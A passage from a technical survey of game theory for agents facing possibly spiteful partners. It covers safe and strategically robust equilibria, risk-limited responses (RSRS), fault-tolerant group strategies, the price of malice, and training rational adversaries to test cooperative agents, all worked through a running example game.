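| Ignores the learner and never changes | An ordinary single-agent learning problem |
| Ignores the learner but changes between games | The number of games needed can grow exponentially with their length |
| Applies a fixed rule to the learner's current policy | The learner may have to try a large share of all its policies |
| Remembers everything the learner has done | The learner may fall short by a fixed amount per game forever |

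The second row is surprising because an adversary with no memory cannot retaliate or set traps. It can still switch among a small set of policies in any order, though, and the learner has to find a policy that does well across all of them. In the third row, learning is difficult because the adversary can respond completely differently to two almost identical policies, so trying one reveals nothing about the other. With two moves, ten states and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about a million billion.

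Nguyen-Tang and Arora get a positive result by assuming that the adversary is *consistent*, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the adversary responds to both in the same way there. If the adversary also has limited memory and never changes its rule, the learner's average regret per game shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The algorithms are impractical for large games because they search through every policy in an exponentially large set.

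Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend this assumption by arguing that a self-interested opponent has good reason to be consistent, because responding arbitrarily does not increase its payoff. That argument doesn't apply to a partner who will give up payoff to do harm. Such a partner might be consistent, but the agent can't assume it will be.

Securing a floor is much easier than finding the best policy. If the adversary minimizes the learner's payoff in every game, the best policy is the maximin policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that an algorithm by Yi Tian and colleagues learns to earn the maximin value however the adversary behaves, with a total shortfall that grows only as √T. An agent can therefore learn to protect itself from a partner whose behavior it could never learn to exploit. However, each game in this setting starts from the same state, so no damage is permanent.

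### Allowing for a partner who is sometimes hostile

In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proposes a compromise between trusting a partner to best-respond and expecting the worst. The agent best-responds to a partner who behaves rationally with probability 1 − ε and arbitrarily with probability ε. In the formal definition, "arbitrarily" means as badly as possible for the agent.

A safe equilibrium exists in every finite game for every ε. Ganzfried proves this for two players by splitting each into one who best-responds and one who tries to harm the other side, then applying Nash's existence theorem to the resulting four-player game. Computing a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium if ε is less than 1.

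In the fallback phase of the example game, a partner of this kind defects with probability 1 − ε and destroys with probability ε. Defecting then earns the agent (1 − ε) − 4ε = 1 − 5ε, and exiting earns it 0.5.

| Probability ε that the partner destroys | Agent defects | Agent exits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Defect |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Defect |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
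| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | Exit |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Exit |

The agent should exit if it expects its partner to destroy in more than one round in ten. But if the partner cooperates whenever it doesn't destroy, cooperating earns the agent 3 − 7ε, where ε is the share of rounds in which the partner destroys. This is better than exiting until ε reaches about 0.36.

A CCC agent with a leniency of 0.05 would stop cooperating at a much lower ε, about 0.02, because its average would then fall below 2.85. If the agent expects an otherwise cooperative partner to destroy in 5% of rounds, it needs a leniency of about 0.12 to keep cooperating.

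In Ganzfried's version of chicken, where each driver loses 10 in a crash, the agent's policy also changes at ε = 0.1. Below that it swerves 90% of the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and above that it always swerves. Other games have an intermediate stage. In a game about which of three targets to defend, the safe choice is the Nash policy up to ε = 0.314, a different mix of the three targets between 0.314 and 0.569, and the maximin policy from 0.569.

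*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the others stay close to their equilibrium behavior. Each player prepares for the worst policy within a distance ε of that behavior. In the simplest version, the distance between two policies is the amount of probability that must shift between moves to turn one policy into the other, multiplied by how far apart those moves are. With ε at 0, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and with a large enough ε each player follows its maximin policy. These *strategically robust equilibria* exist under the standard assumptions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium, and in games with finitely many moves they are no harder to compute than Nash equilibria.

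If all moves in the example game are one unit apart, a partner within ε of constant defection can play Destroy in a fraction ε of the rounds, so the agent should exit when ε exceeds 0.1, as before. If a designer considers Destroy an unlikely slip and places it two units from Defect, the limit rises to 0.2.

Lanzetti and colleagues describe a self-driving car approaching a family that wants to cross the road. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, which is disastrous if the family steps out after all. If both sides follow their maximin policies, the car stops and the family waits, so neither makes progress. At a suitable ε, in the robust equilibrium, the car slows down and the family waits. In several of their experiments, this kind of caution raised every player's payoff.

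In both approaches, the agent must choose ε in advance. It could estimate ε from how often its partner has destroyed value so far, but a partner who means harm can behave well until the estimate is low and then start destroying value.

### Risking only what the agent can afford

Damer and Gini's method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS), adjusts the agent's caution during play. The agent starts with a prediction of its partner's moves and assumes that the partner will follow it with probability w and otherwise best-respond. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that earn at least v − r against every possible move, where v is its security level and r is a risk allowance.

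Suppose that in the fallback phase the agent defects with probability x and exits otherwise. It earns 0.5 + 0.5x against a defector and 0.5 − 4.5x against a destroyer. The allowance r therefore limits x to r/4.5, so defecting raises the agent's payoff against a defector by at most r/9.

The allowance follows a rule from an earlier method by McCracken and Bowling. After each round n, it grows by whatever the agent earned above its security level or shrinks by the shortfall, and it also gains a bonus of 1/n. These bonuses add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, so no partner can push the agent's expected total more than about 7.5 below the 500 it would get by always exiting.

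This protection hardly affects what the agent earns from a selfish partner. The allowance starts at 1, and if the partner always defects and the agent predicts this correctly, the allowance grows quickly enough that the agent always defects from the eighth round on. The delay reduces its total payoff by about 1.5. To cooperate in the first round, the agent would need a starting allowance of 4.5, and it could then lose about 11 to a hostile partner over 1,000 rounds.

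Damer and Gini tested RSRS over 100 rounds against partners that knew the agent's current mix of moves. In a five-move game similar to rock-paper-scissors, RSRS took 10 to 20 rounds to recognize a best-responding partner, and then exploited it. Against a partner that minimized the agent's payoff, RSRS quickly settled on its maximin policy.

The agent was slower to react to a partner that changed its behavior after 50 rounds, because it had built up a large allowance by then. In the example game, 100 rounds of mutual defection would build up enough allowance for the partner to destroy value about 11 times before the agent began to exit. The agent's total would still be near or above its security level, because it would lose only what it had gained earlier.

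RSRS also does poorly with mildly hostile partners, who hold it to its security level. Damer and Gini suggest that giving these partners more reason to cooperate might work better. Raising a CCC agent's leniency is one way to do this.

### Changing the game

A better exit option can extend the payoff guarantee to every partner. Suppose Exit gave the agent 1.5 instead of 0.5. Mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium, because the agent could get more by exiting. In every equilibrium of the single round, the agent would exit and get 1.5. Exit would also be its maximin policy, so the agent would get the full equilibrium payoff from its fallback even against a partner who always destroys.

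But this change would make the agent unforgiving. If its partner defected in the first round, the agent would fall back on Exit and earn 1.5 a round, so its average could never climb back to 2.85. When the agent falls back on defecting instead, its average can recover if the partner cooperates. The "Cooperation Wins" theorem doesn't cover an agent that falls back on Exit, because it assumes that occasional lapses against a cooperator don't lower the agent's average. The agent would need another way back to cooperation, such as trying again after a fixed time, as amTFT does.

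Another option is to limit the damage. If Destroy left a defecting agent with 0 instead of −4, a shortsighted partner would use it only if its spite weight λ was above 1, rather than above 0.2. Fining the partner 4 each time it destroys would also raise the threshold to 1. A fine would not deter a partner that is indifferent to its own payoff, but the limit on damage would still ensure that a defecting agent never gets less than 0.

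A limit on how fast the partner can do damage gives the agent time to react. Suppose the partner could kill at most a tenth of the lake's breeding fish each season, and the agent needed five seasons to notice. At least 59% of the fish would still be alive, and the agent could start guarding them.

### Groups that tolerate a few arbitrary players

Engineers often design computer networks to keep working even if some machines fail or lie. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, applied similar ideas to games. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, summarizes the definitions:

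- A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating.
- It is *t-immune* if no player who sticks to its strategy is worse off when up to t others deviate.
- It is *(k, t)-robust* if it is both.

A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, so it guarantees no immunity. Halpern gives the example of a group of bargainers who each get 2 if they all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, but a single departure reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

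*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) treats the t deviating players as having unknown utilities, so they need not be irrational. A spiteful partner also fits this description.

A single round of the example game has no (1, 1)-robust pair of strategies, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium and a partner who deviates from it can hurt the agent by destroying value. If the payoff from Exit were 1.5, the agent exiting and the partner defecting would be an equilibrium in which neither could hurt the other. This pair would still fail the stricter formal definition in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, which also requires that the agent have no reason to change its move whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperated, the agent would prefer to defect.

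Robust strategies are easier to find in larger groups with a mediator whom everyone trusts. Abraham and colleagues worked out when the players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. They can do so without knowing one another's utilities if there are more than 3k + 3t players, where k is the number of selfish deviators to be tolerated and t is the number of players who may behave arbitrarily. Tolerating one of each therefore takes at least seven players. Cryptography with a system of public keys reduces the number to three, if the players accept an approximate result.

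All of these results require more than two players, so an agent with a single partner cannot rely on them. Larger groups can also lack protection. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models for cryptocurrencies, cites a proof that no protocol is (k, t)-robust if any player may crash, communication is necessary, and communicating lowers a player's payoff.

A few malicious players can have a large effect on the rest of the group. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the *price of malice* to measure this effect. It is the cost to the selfish players in the worst equilibrium with malicious players, divided by their cost in the worst equilibrium without malicious players.

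In their main example, each computer on a grid can install antivirus software at a cost of 1 or risk losing L to a virus. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all connected neighbors that lack the software. Malicious computers falsely claim to have it.

Suppose every second column in a 100 by 100 grid of computers has the software, and L is 100. The unprotected computers form separate columns of 100, so each has a 1% chance of infection and an expected loss of 1, the same as the cost of the software. The total cost is 10,000. Ten liars, one in each of ten consecutive protected columns, can join eleven unprotected columns into one block. The expected loss of each selfish computer in that block rises to 11.1, and the total cost rises to 21,100. With 20 liars, the total cost is 52,400. The damage grows roughly with the square of the number of liars.

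This calculation assumes that the selfish players don't know about the liars. If they know how many liars there are and prepare for the worst, more of them may install the software. Moscibroda and colleagues argue that this "fear factor" could even leave the group better off than it would be with no liars.

### Testing with saboteurs

A direct way to test an agent's protection is to train an adversary to minimize the agent's reward. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) explains why this test reveals little in cooperative games. In one of its environments, two players earn a reward by collecting coins of the same color and then meeting. The adversary learned to collect no coins, so every agent tested scored 0, however well it had been trained.

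Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner could follow. Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, aims to ensure this by giving the adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximize its own reward with the manipulator, while the manipulator steers it toward behavior that works badly with the agent under test. The method does not formally guarantee that the adversary ends up fully rational.

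These restricted adversaries find weaknesses. In the coin game, an agent trained only with itself scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against the most effective rational attack. An agent trained with one version of the new method scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 against the same attack. In the cooking game Overcooked, a self-trained agent earned 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent had learned a routine in which the two cooks move around each other clockwise, and the adversary went counterclockwise.

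The restriction leaves deliberate sabotage untested. In the example game, Destroy is never a best response to anything the agent does, so a rational adversary can't use it. If the agent always defects, the worst such an adversary can do is defect too, so the agent would earn 1 and pass the test, although a saboteur could hold it to −4.

An unrestricted attack is informative only in some games. In the coin game, a partner who collects nothing limits every agent's score to 0, so the agent's security level is 0 and no training could improve on it. In the example game, an unrestricted attack would distinguish a CCC agent from one that switches to Exit. Testers could therefore keep the unrestricted attack and compare the agent's score with its security level.

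The test could also keep the rationality requirement and change the adversary's goal to its own payoff minus λ times the agent's. With λ above 0.2, Destroy becomes the best response to constant defection, so the test could find it. Repeating the test with different values of λ would show how much spite the agent can withstand.
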